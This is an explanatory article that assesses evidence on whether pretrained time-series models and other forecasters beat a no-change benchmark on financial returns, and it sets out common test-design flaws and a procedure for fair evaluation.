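A less familiar problem affected the rank correlation within each day, which compares the ranking of the day's forecasts with the ranking of the returns that followed. Kronos averaged 0.188 at 30 minutes, less than the 0.348 scored by a simple rule that always forecasts a move back to the average price of the last 400 minutes. Even 0.188 would be remarkable if it reflected real skill.

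Such a rule can score well even on unpredictable prices. Suppose a price jumps once at midday and barely moves otherwise. If it jumps up, the morning prices are the day's lowest, and the last of them comes just before the large rise. If it jumps down, the morning prices are the day's highest, and the last of them comes just before the large fall. In both cases, returns look better after low prices than after high ones. But nobody could have known in the morning whether the current price would turn out to be low or high for the day.

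Upadhyay proves that this effect creates a positive expected covariance on a pure random walk. On Nasdaq returns with their real sizes but random signs, the simple rule still had an average score of 0.331, about 95 percent of its score on the real data. When Upadhyay ranked the forecasts from all days together, Kronos's correlation was −0.032.

Moirai 2.0 forecast volatility better than HAR but worse than the EWMA included in its own input. At five minutes, its QLIKE loss was 2.9 percent lower than HAR's on Nasdaq futures and 1.9 percent lower on S&P futures, while the EWMA's loss was 4.5 and 3.2 percent lower than HAR's. On the autumn 2026 data, no model beat HAR at any horizon.

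Kronos's forecasts of the next day's Nasdaq return looked promising in the main test, where their rank correlation with the outcomes was 0.116 (p = 0.015). But trading on them would have earned about $4,700 per contract, compared with $13,600 for holding the contract, and the correlation disappeared in the later data. The S&P forecasts passed both requirements in the later data, but this was one of four results examined after the main test had failed, and Upadhyay does not claim it as a success.

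### What the futures test could have detected

A finding of no skill is informative only if the test could have detected skill. Upadhyay therefore created artificial data with a known signal. The data kept the real sizes of the one-minute returns, but each return had the same sign as the previous one with a chosen probability. An "oracle" that knew this probability made the best possible forecasts.

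When signs repeated less than about 60 percent of the time, even the oracle usually failed to show a statistically convincing advantage across 2,000 forecasts. If all one-minute movements were the same size, a 60 percent chance of repetition would give an R² of about 0.9 percent at five minutes. The test therefore can't rule out a realistic amount of predictability in index futures, but it does show that these models did not turn any such signal into more accurate forecasts.

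The next table shows how they performed on a very strong signal, in which signs repeat 80 percent of the time. The figures are averages over 11 artificial datasets for each market, except the oracle's five-minute figures, which come from a single run.

| Forecaster | Error relative to no change, 5 minutes | Error relative to no change, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.91 to 0.93 | about 0.99 |
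| Chronos-2 and TiRex | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.07 to 1.12 |

The pretrained models captured part of the signal at five minutes but did worse than the no-change forecast at 30 minutes, even though it was possible to beat. A ridge regression with 20 inputs detected the five-minute signal in all 11 datasets, although it had an advantage because Upadhyay fitted it to data from the same artificial process. The pretrained models' poor results on real futures therefore probably reflect both a lack of signal and a limited ability to use a weak one.

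The test does not rule out making money from the forecasts. For a rule that buys when the forecast is positive and sells when it is negative, the 95 percent interval for the average gain extended above trading costs in 60 percent of the Nasdaq cases and 29 percent of the S&P cases. The test also excluded newer versions of some of the models, such as TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2, because they came out too late.

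### Five shares over 20 days

Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin tested whether a pretrained model forecasts a single share better than a network trained on that share's history. They forecast daily simple and log returns up to 20 business days ahead for Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, JPMorgan and Meta. This made ten tasks, each with ten test periods between August 2024 and February 2026. They compared six pretrained models with five networks trained separately on each share, and gave every model 512 days of history per forecast.

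A pretrained model performed best on eight of the ten tasks. But in the results for simple returns, the best model for a share was often worse than forecasting a return of zero every day.

| Share | Best model | Mean absolute error relative to zero forecast | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | TimesFM 2.5 | 3.2% larger | 0.9999 |
| Amazon | Chronos | 8.6% smaller | 0.0421 |
| Alphabet | Moirai 2.0 | 22.9% smaller | 0.0421 |
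| JPMorgan | TimesFM 2.5 | 4.7% larger | 0.9999 |
| Meta | iTransformer (trained on the share) | 5.2% larger | 0.9838 |

Only the Amazon and Alphabet results were statistically significant, and the p-values are not adjusted for the number of models and shares tested. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin treat the results as exploratory.

The Alphabet result is also too good to rely on until someone reproduces it. If the distribution of errors kept the same shape, a 22.9 percent reduction in absolute error would correspond to an R² of about 40 percent, whereas studies of daily share returns typically find less than 1 percent. Elsewhere, the paper describes its skill scores as around 0.001, far smaller than the 0.229 in its tables.

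The pretrained models' eight wins are still useful evidence for choosing a model. A network trained from scratch on only a few thousand days of data easily fits noise, so a pretrained model is the safer of the two. The no-change forecast was safer than either on three of the five shares.

Tests on more assets support the same conclusion. Upadhyay cites a study by Konat and Sarwas in which four pretrained models did not beat a random walk on 19 fixed-income and currency instruments. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes FinVerse, a benchmark that compared 43 pretrained models on 116,897 financial series. Models that ranked high on general benchmarks did not necessarily rank high on FinVerse.

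### Whether the models had already seen the data

Developers train these models on large public archives, which may include the series that researchers later use to test them. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) distinguishes direct leakage, where the training data included the test series itself, from indirect leakage, where it included closely related series. For example, a model trained on the S&P 500's prices for 2022 has information about how most large US shares moved that year.

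Yang and colleagues measured direct leakage on daily rainfall. Chronos's training files contain records from some US rain gauges but not from others nearby, so the researchers compared its forecasts for the two groups over the same years. Chronos was slightly less accurate on the gauges in its training data, which were harder to forecast. After adjusting for this difficulty, the researchers could rule out an advantage for those gauges of more than about 5 percent on the model's own training measure. They also added copies of series to several models' training data. Most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures to an exact copy before their forecasts of it detectably improved. Chronos's original training would have included each day of the rainfall records only about once.

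These results are less reassuring for finance. Even a 1 percent advantage would be larger than most genuine improvements in return forecasts. Popular price series may also appear in many public datasets, so a model could be trained on them far more often than on data from one rain gauge. Indirect leakage may matter even more, because share prices move together. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a small network on correlated series from the test period changed its error by about 12 percent on average. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) says that how large this effect is in real pretrained models is still largely unknown, and calls for tests that use only data from after training.

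Contamination usually makes a model look better than it is, so it can't easily explain why pretrained models lose to the no-change forecast. In Upadhyay's test, Chronos's error was 8.6 percent higher than the no-change forecast's in years before its training cutoff and 8.4 percent higher afterwards, so there is no sign that it had memorised prices. Contamination is a greater concern when a pretrained model wins. According to Zhu and Cai, fine-tuning a model only on older data does not rule it out, because the original training may already have included the test period.

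### Ranking shares instead of forecasting one price

Rahimikia and colleagues avoided contamination by training their own versions of Chronos and TimesFM from scratch on financial data, once for each test year, using only data from earlier years. Their data cover daily returns over 34 years in 94 countries and regions, and the tests span 23 years. Each model forecast every share's next-day return minus the risk-free interest rate. They then simulated buying the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and short-selling the tenth with the lowest.

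The table shows results for US shares before trading costs, with 512 days of history per forecast. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the strongest conventional benchmark. R² is measured against a forecast of zero.

| Model | R² | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 47.0% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, off the shelf | −1.37% | 20.2% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −1.89% | about 0 | 0.07 or less |
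| Chronos, trained on financial data | below CatBoost's | 36.8% | 5.42 |

Training on financial data almost doubled the Sharpe ratio of the off-the-shelf model. A small version of TimesFM trained on global returns and company characteristics reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62. Adding artificial series to the training data helped about as much as adding the characteristics, so the amount and variety of data may matter more than their financial content. But 7.62 was the best result from many configurations, and the pretrained models did not consistently beat CatBoost.

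None of the R² values in the table is positive, so a forecast of zero for every share would have had a slightly lower squared error than even CatBoost. The portfolio depends only on the order of the forecasts, however, and a model can rank shares well even when its forecasts are less accurate than zero. If a model forecasts returns of 3, 2 and 1 percent for three shares whose true expected returns are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 percent, it ranks them perfectly even though its forecasts are 100 times too large.

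A portfolio also averages out much of the noise in individual shares. Suppose that 1,000 shares have daily returns with a standard deviation of 2 percent, and that a model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.02 with those returns. Even if perfectly scaled, the forecasts would have an R² of only 0.04 percent. For a single share, the correlation would be two standard errors from zero only after about 40 years of daily forecasts. But across all 1,000 shares, the top tenth by forecast would beat the average by about 0.07 percent a day, and the bottom tenth would trail it by the same amount. A portfolio split equally between buying the top tenth and shorting the bottom tenth would gain about 0.07 percent a day. If the shares' random movements were independent, its annual Sharpe ratio would be about 8.

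Shares do move together, so a real portfolio would do less well, but the example shows how a signal too weak to notice in one price can look enormous in a ranking. Costs are also decisive. If replacing the whole portfolio every day costs 0.1 percent each time, the gain of 0.07 percent becomes a loss of 0.03 percent.

Rahimikia and colleagues found similar results. Only some of their models kept a positive Sharpe ratio with trading costs of 0.2 percent, and every model in their cost tables had a negative one at 0.4 percent. The headline portfolios also weight all companies equally, which makes them more expensive to trade.

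Some other positive results for finance-specific models use a weaker comparison. *FinCast* (2025) introduces a pretrained model whose mean squared error was on average 20 percent lower than that of existing models on 3,632 series of share, currency, futures and cryptocurrency prices. This doesn't show that FinCast beats the no-change forecast. If the existing models' mean squared error were 25 percent higher than the no-change forecast's, a 20 percent reduction would only make FinCast as accurate as the no-change forecast.

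### Calling the direction correctly

A forecaster who can predict whether a price will rise or fall can improve the no-change forecast directly. Zhang (2024), in *Movement Prediction-Adjusted Naive Forecast*, does this by starting from the latest price and adding or subtracting a small amount:

Forecast = Pₜ ± k × m

The sign is the predicted direction, m is the average absolute past price change, and k is a scaling factor based on how often past direction forecasts were correct. On eight financial series, with directions correct about 55 percent of the time, this method generally beat the no-change forecast, the drift forecast, an ARIMA(0,1,1) model and linear regression.

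The size of the possible gain follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability of a correct direction, and suppose it is the same for large and small movements. The R² relative to no change is then

[2k(2p − 1) − k²] × m²/σ²

where σ² is the average squared price change. The best k is 2p − 1, or 0.1 when p is 55 percent. For normally distributed changes, m²/σ² is 0.64, so the R² is about 0.6 percent and the typical error is 0.3 percent smaller.

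The method is sensitive to overconfidence. If the predicted directions were correct 60 percent of the time on past data but are correct only 55 percent in future, k will be 0.2 when it should be 0.1, and the gain over the no-change forecast disappears. With a higher k, the forecast is worse than no change.

Zhang's adjustment is a sensible way to use a good direction forecast, but it does not produce one, and reaching 55 percent accuracy is the harder problem. By the hit-rate formula given earlier, a daily forecast that is right 55 percent of the time would normally have an R² of about 2.4 percent, well above what studies of daily share returns typically find. Rahimikia and colleagues' finance-trained Chronos was right 51.36 percent of the time. At that accuracy, Zhang's adjustment would give an R² of about 0.05 percent.

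### Systems that read the news

All the models above forecast mainly from past prices, returns or trading volume, which every trader can see. A language model that reads news or company reports uses different information, so its success depends on whether it can interpret that information before prices fully reflect it. The poor record of price-based models is weak evidence about whether a language model can do this.

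Zhu and Cai's survey, which covers research up to August 2026, describes some encouraging evidence from Lopez-Lira and Tang, who used GPT models to classify news headlines published after the models' training data ended. The classifications helped predict later share price movements, especially for smaller companies and bad news, but the effect weakened as more investors adopted the technology. Part of the price reaction also comes too quickly for anyone to trade on.

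Contamination is also a serious problem because language models can recall past prices and events from their training data, and hiding a company's name does not reliably prevent this. Zhu and Cai found no public evidence that any general type of AI system earns lasting profits after costs and risk across different market conditions, though they note that trading firms may have better, undisclosed systems.

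## How test design can create a false win

Even when the training data are uncontaminated, a badly designed test can make a model look skilful when it isn't. The usual faults are using a benchmark that is too easy to beat, choosing the winner after seeing the results, testing the wrong hypothesis, and calculating profit without trading costs.

### Averaged prices

Central banks often forecast the average exchange rate over a month because exports and inflation depend on the rate throughout the month, not just on its last day. A researcher using these averages may take "no change" to mean that next month's average will equal this month's. That forecast is easy to beat even if daily prices follow a random walk.

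Suppose a currency trades at 100 for the first half of a month and at 110 for the second half. The month's average is 105, but the best forecast of next month's average is the latest price, 110. Although nobody can predict the price itself, anyone who looks at the latest price can "predict" a rise of 5 in the average.

To see how large the effect is, take months of n trading days and a random walk with daily steps of variance σ². Let z be the last price of this month. Next month's average differs from z by

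(1/n)[nε₁ + (n − 1)ε₂ + … + εₙ]

because the first day's step affects all n prices and the last day's step affects only one. The mean squared error of forecasting with z is therefore

σ²(1² + 2² + … + n²)/n² = σ²(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6n

A forecast equal to this month's average has the same error plus the gap between z and that average. The gap depends only on this month's steps, and its variance is σ²(n − 1)(2n − 1)/6n. The two parts are independent, so their variances add up to

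σ²(2n² + 1)/3n

In a month with 21 trading days, forecasting with the last price gives a mean squared error of 7.5σ², which is 46 percent lower than the 14.0σ² from forecasting with the monthly average, even though the price is completely unpredictable. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, cites a similar theoretical gap of 44 percent. Its simulation of a random walk gives a root mean squared error (RMSE) ratio of 0.73, which matches the formula for 21 days.

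The last price also indicates whether the monthly average will rise or fall. In the same simulation, forecasts based on it got the direction right 74 percent of the time one month ahead, a hit rate that would be extraordinary for an actual price rather than an average.

The advantage from averaging shrinks quickly at longer horizons, because both forecasts miss the same later movements. For a random walk, the advantage is 12 percent of the mean squared error at three months, 3 percent at a year and less than 1 percent at three years. Averaging can therefore explain an impressive one-month result, but very little of the evidence that exchange rates return towards purchasing power parity over several years.

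A model can benefit from averaging even without daily prices. The statistician Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that changes in the averages of a random walk are predictable from past changes. For monthly averages, the correlation between successive changes is about 0.25. By the ARIMA(0,1,1) formula given earlier, a model that uses this correlation has an R² of almost 7 percent against the monthly-average benchmark.

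### False and real wins on exchange rates

The Reserve Bank paper reviews 37 studies that forecast monthly, quarterly or yearly averages, including Meese and Rogoff's work on the trade-weighted dollar. All of them used the period average rather than the last price as their no-change benchmark. The paper also covers more than 100 studies that forecast the rate at a particular moment, such as the end of a month. Those studies used a matching benchmark, so averaging does not undermine their results.

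The paper then tests simple models on four kinds of exchange rate for 83 countries from January 2004 to September 2022, using only data that forecasters would have had at the time. A bilateral rate compares a currency with the dollar, while an effective rate compares it with a trade-weighted group of currencies. Each has a nominal version and a real version, which adjusts for consumer prices.

The table shows results for forecasts one month ahead. The model is an autoregression fitted to daily rates, with its daily forecasts averaged over the month. The last two columns give the share of countries in which the model had a significantly lower squared error than each benchmark.

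| Exchange rate | Typical error of last day's rate relative to monthly average | Model beat monthly average | Model beat last day's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal bilateral | 0.76 | 74% | 3% |
| Real bilateral | 0.87 | 81% | 31% |
| Nominal effective | 0.96 | 54% | 37% |
| Real effective | 0.97 | 65% | 56% |

For nominal bilateral rates, the model seemed to succeed in three-quarters of the countries, but against the correct benchmark it succeeded in 3 percent, about what chance would produce.

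Models fitted only to monthly averages show Working's effect. With a single lag, they beat the monthly-average benchmark for nominal bilateral rates in 3 percent of countries. With the number of lags chosen from the data, they beat that benchmark in 26 percent of countries, but they beat the last day's rate in only 3 percent.

For effective rates, by contrast, the model often beat the correct benchmark, the last day's rate, as well, but only by a little. Measured against the monthly average, the model's median error ratio was about 0.95, compared with 0.96 or 0.97 for the last day's rate, so the model's typical error was only 1 or 2 percent lower than that of the last day's rate. Among countries with floating currencies, the model significantly beat the last day's real effective rate in a third of cases, but the percentages suggest that this group contains only about nine countries.

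*Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* interprets the results as evidence that effective rates are not random walks but does not isolate the cause, which could be noise in the daily figures. An error in one partner's recorded rate would distort the last day's value but mostly cancel out in a monthly average, which would also explain why the last day's rate has such a small advantage here. Predictability from such errors would help a central bank forecast its effective rate but give traders nothing to exploit.

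### Oil prices

Research on oil prices had the same problem, because economists usually forecast the inflation-adjusted monthly average price. In *Realtime Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, Baumeister and Kilian reported mean squared errors up to 25 percent lower than those of a no-change forecast at one month ahead and up to 24 percent lower at three months. They noted the contrast with other asset prices.

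For a random walk, using the last price instead of the monthly average would reduce the error by 46 percent at one month and 12 percent at three months. Averaging could therefore account for all of the one-month gain but only about half of the three-month gain. But the reported figures are the best of several results, so they probably overstate what a forecaster could have expected.

In *Forecasts of the real price of oil revisited*, Ellwanger and Snudden (2023) compared published forecasting methods with the last price of the month. For forecasts one month ahead, the last price was more accurate than every method that had beaten the monthly average.

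An earlier working paper, *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* (2020) by Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden, found one exception. Forecasts based on oil futures prices significantly beat the last monthly price, but only more than six months ahead. The paper also found that standard models were considerably more accurate when fitted to closing prices instead of averages. So a forecaster who needs a monthly average should still start from the latest daily price.

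### Repeating the last return

A benchmark can also be too weak because the researcher applies "no change" to returns instead of prices. Software that repeats the latest value will then forecast that tomorrow's return equals today's, which is a much weaker benchmark than a zero forecast.

The mistake is easy to miss in a MASE score because the weak benchmark is part of the formula. As noted earlier, a zero forecast scores about 0.71 on independent, normally distributed returns with a mean of zero, so a score below 1 is no evidence of skill.

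*TailDART* (Chiang, Cambria and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare a small pretrained model with five others. The test covered 73 series, including currencies, shares, bonds and cryptocurrencies, and more than 85,000 forecasts of daily, weekly and monthly returns. The paper interprets a score below 1 as better than a naive forecast. All the models had average scores between 0.80 and 0.91, but the comparison does not include a forecast of zero.

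A zero forecast would probably score somewhat above 0.71 in this test. Some histories contain as few as four returns, so the average change that the score divides by is sometimes very small by chance, which raises the average score. With the paper's mix of history lengths, a rough calculation for independent normal returns gives a zero forecast a score of 0.75 to 0.78, depending on the frequency. Every model scored worse than that. Real returns have changing volatility, which could raise the zero forecast's score too, so the calculation does not prove that a zero forecast would beat the models.

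Chiang and colleagues mainly argue that a small model can be fast and nearly as accurate as larger ones. The missing row does not affect that comparison, but it matters for judging whether any of the models can forecast returns.

### Reporting the best of many models

Even with the right benchmark, a researcher who tries enough models will eventually find one that beats it. If a test wrongly declares a useless model successful 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one false success among k independent models is

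1 − 0.95ᵏ

If several models are no better than the naive forecast and each is tested independently at the 5 percent significance level, the chance that at least one appears to beat it is 23 percent for five models, 64 percent for 20 and 99 percent for 100. Similar models tend to succeed and fail together, which lowers the chance, but each extra choice in the test design adds more attempts. Five models, four sets of inputs, three horizons and two test periods make 120 combinations.

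The winner's measured accuracy can also look realistic. Suppose a model's forecasts are unrelated to returns and a tenth their size. Its expected R² against a zero forecast is −1 percent, but over a test of T days the measured R² varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.2/√T. The table gives the average R² of the best of several independent models of this kind.

| Models tried | Best R² after 250 days | Best R² after 1,000 days |
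|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0% | −1.0% |
| 5 | 0.5% | −0.3% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 0.6% |

With a year of daily data, the best of 20 useless models appears more accurate than most published forecasts of daily share returns. Four years of data reduce the problem but don't remove it.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. In Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin's study of five shares, the two successful results each had a p-value of 0.0421. Correcting for five shares lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, so neither result would pass, even before correcting for the 11 models tried on each share. Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when the models are similar. Halbert White's "reality check", published in 2000, accounts for similarities between all the models tried when estimating how large the best model's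 advantage would be by luck.

Both corrections require counting every attempt, including those the researcher abandoned. A safer approach is to choose one model using earlier data and test only that model on the final period. The chance of a false success is then 5 percent again, provided nobody changes the model after seeing the result.

### What the Clark-West test measures

Researchers often compare a no-change forecast with a regression that would produce the same forecast if all its coefficients were zero. Statisticians call such models nested. The Clark-West test adjusts for the accuracy the regression loses by estimating those coefficients.

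If the return is r and the regression's forecast is f, the regression's squared error is lower than a zero forecast's by 2rf − f².

If returns are unpredictable, the average of rf is zero and the regression loses by the average of f². Clark and West (2006), in *Using out-of-sample mean squared prediction errors to test the martingale difference hypothesis*, developed the test, which adds f² back:

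r² − [(r − f)² − f²] = 2rf

The test then checks whether the average of 2rf is significantly above zero, meaning that the forecasts tend to have the same sign as the returns. This is a sensible way to look for a signal, but the regression is more accurate than the no-change forecast only if the average of 2rf is larger than the average of f², which is a much stricter condition.

The two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose forecasts have a correlation of 0.05 with daily returns and are 30 percent as large as the returns, a size that a regression with ten weak predictors and about 110 observations can easily produce. The table shows the expected results after 2,500 days, or about ten years.

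| Measure | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Clark-West statistic | 2.5 (significant evidence of a signal) |
| R² against no change | −6% |
| Diebold-Mariano statistic | −4.9 (regression significantly less accurate) |

Anyone who had used the regression's forecasts would have done clearly worse than by assuming no change, but a study that reported only the first row would seem to show that the regression beats the random walk.

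The signal in this example is still useful. If the forecaster multiplied every forecast by one-sixth, the expected R² would rise from −6 to 0.25 percent. But the forecaster would have to estimate the multiplier from earlier data, and an error in that estimate could erase such a small gain. A significant Clark-West result is therefore a reason to try shrinking the forecasts and then measure their accuracy again.

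### Profits before trading costs

Some researchers avoid the problem of tiny improvements in accuracy by testing a trading strategy instead, which can reveal information that R² misses. In the simulations in *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios*, out-of-sample R² stayed negative even when the predictors contained real information about the market. But portfolios that varied their market holdings with the predictor earned a positive average return beyond what their market exposure explained. When the predictors were useless, that extra return averaged zero.

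A simulated profit can still disappear once the trader pays to trade. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts the direction of a share's daily return 52 percent of the time, and the average absolute movement is 0.8 percent. A strategy that buys before predicted rises and sells short before predicted falls gains, on average,

(0.52 − 0.48) × 0.8% = 0.032% a day

In this example, trading on the forecast gains 8 percent over 250 trading days before costs. Switching between owning the share and selling it short takes two trades, which together cost 0.1 percent. The gain after costs therefore depends on how often the forecast changes direction.

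| Average time between switches | Trading costs per year | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 12.5% | −4.5% |
| 5 days | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 20 days | 1.25% | 6.75% |

All three strategies have the same accuracy and the same profit before costs. If the forecast's direction were as random as a coin toss, it would change every two days on average, and the strategy would lose money.

Other details of the simulation can create profits that no trader could have earned. A forecast that uses today's closing price is ready only after the close, so the strategy should buy at a later price. The simulation should also include the fee for borrowing shares to sell short. A large order moves the price against the trader, especially in shares of small companies.

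The strategy needs a benchmark too. In a rising market, a model that nearly always predicts a rise will make money without any skill, so it should be compared with holding the asset at the same level of risk. Even then, one year of results is weak evidence of skill. With a daily standard deviation of 1 percent, the annual result varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 16 percent, twice the average gain before costs in the example.

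### A procedure for a fair test

1. Define the exact price to forecast and the moment of the forecast. If the target is a monthly average, use the latest daily price as the no-change benchmark.

2. Score the no-change forecast on the same dates as the models. In a table of returns, this means a row for a forecast of zero. For shares, add the historical mean, especially at horizons of a year or more.

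3. Before looking at the test data, write down the models, inputs, horizons and error measure, and keep a record of every version tried.

4. Use earlier data to choose a model and to set the size of its forecasts. For a pretrained model, start the test after its training data end, so that contamination cannot explain a win.

5. Report the error relative to the benchmark, with a Diebold-Mariano test. A Clark-West test can be added as evidence of a signal, but not as evidence of greater accuracy. Correlations between price levels, or between rankings within a day, should not count as wins.

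6. Adjust the significance threshold for the number of models and settings tested.

7. Run the whole procedure on simulated random walks, or on real returns with randomly chosen signs. If a model still appears to win more often than chance allows, the test has a fault.

8. Work out what the test could detect. With constant volatility, a correctly sized forecast needs about 16/R² observations for its advantage to reach two standard errors, or 3,200 when R² is 0.5 percent. A shorter test that finds no advantage does not show that there is no signal.

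9. If the claim is about profit, simulate the trades at prices available after each forecast, subtract all costs and compare the result with holding the asset.

10. Repeat the test, unchanged, on data that did not exist when the researcher designed it.
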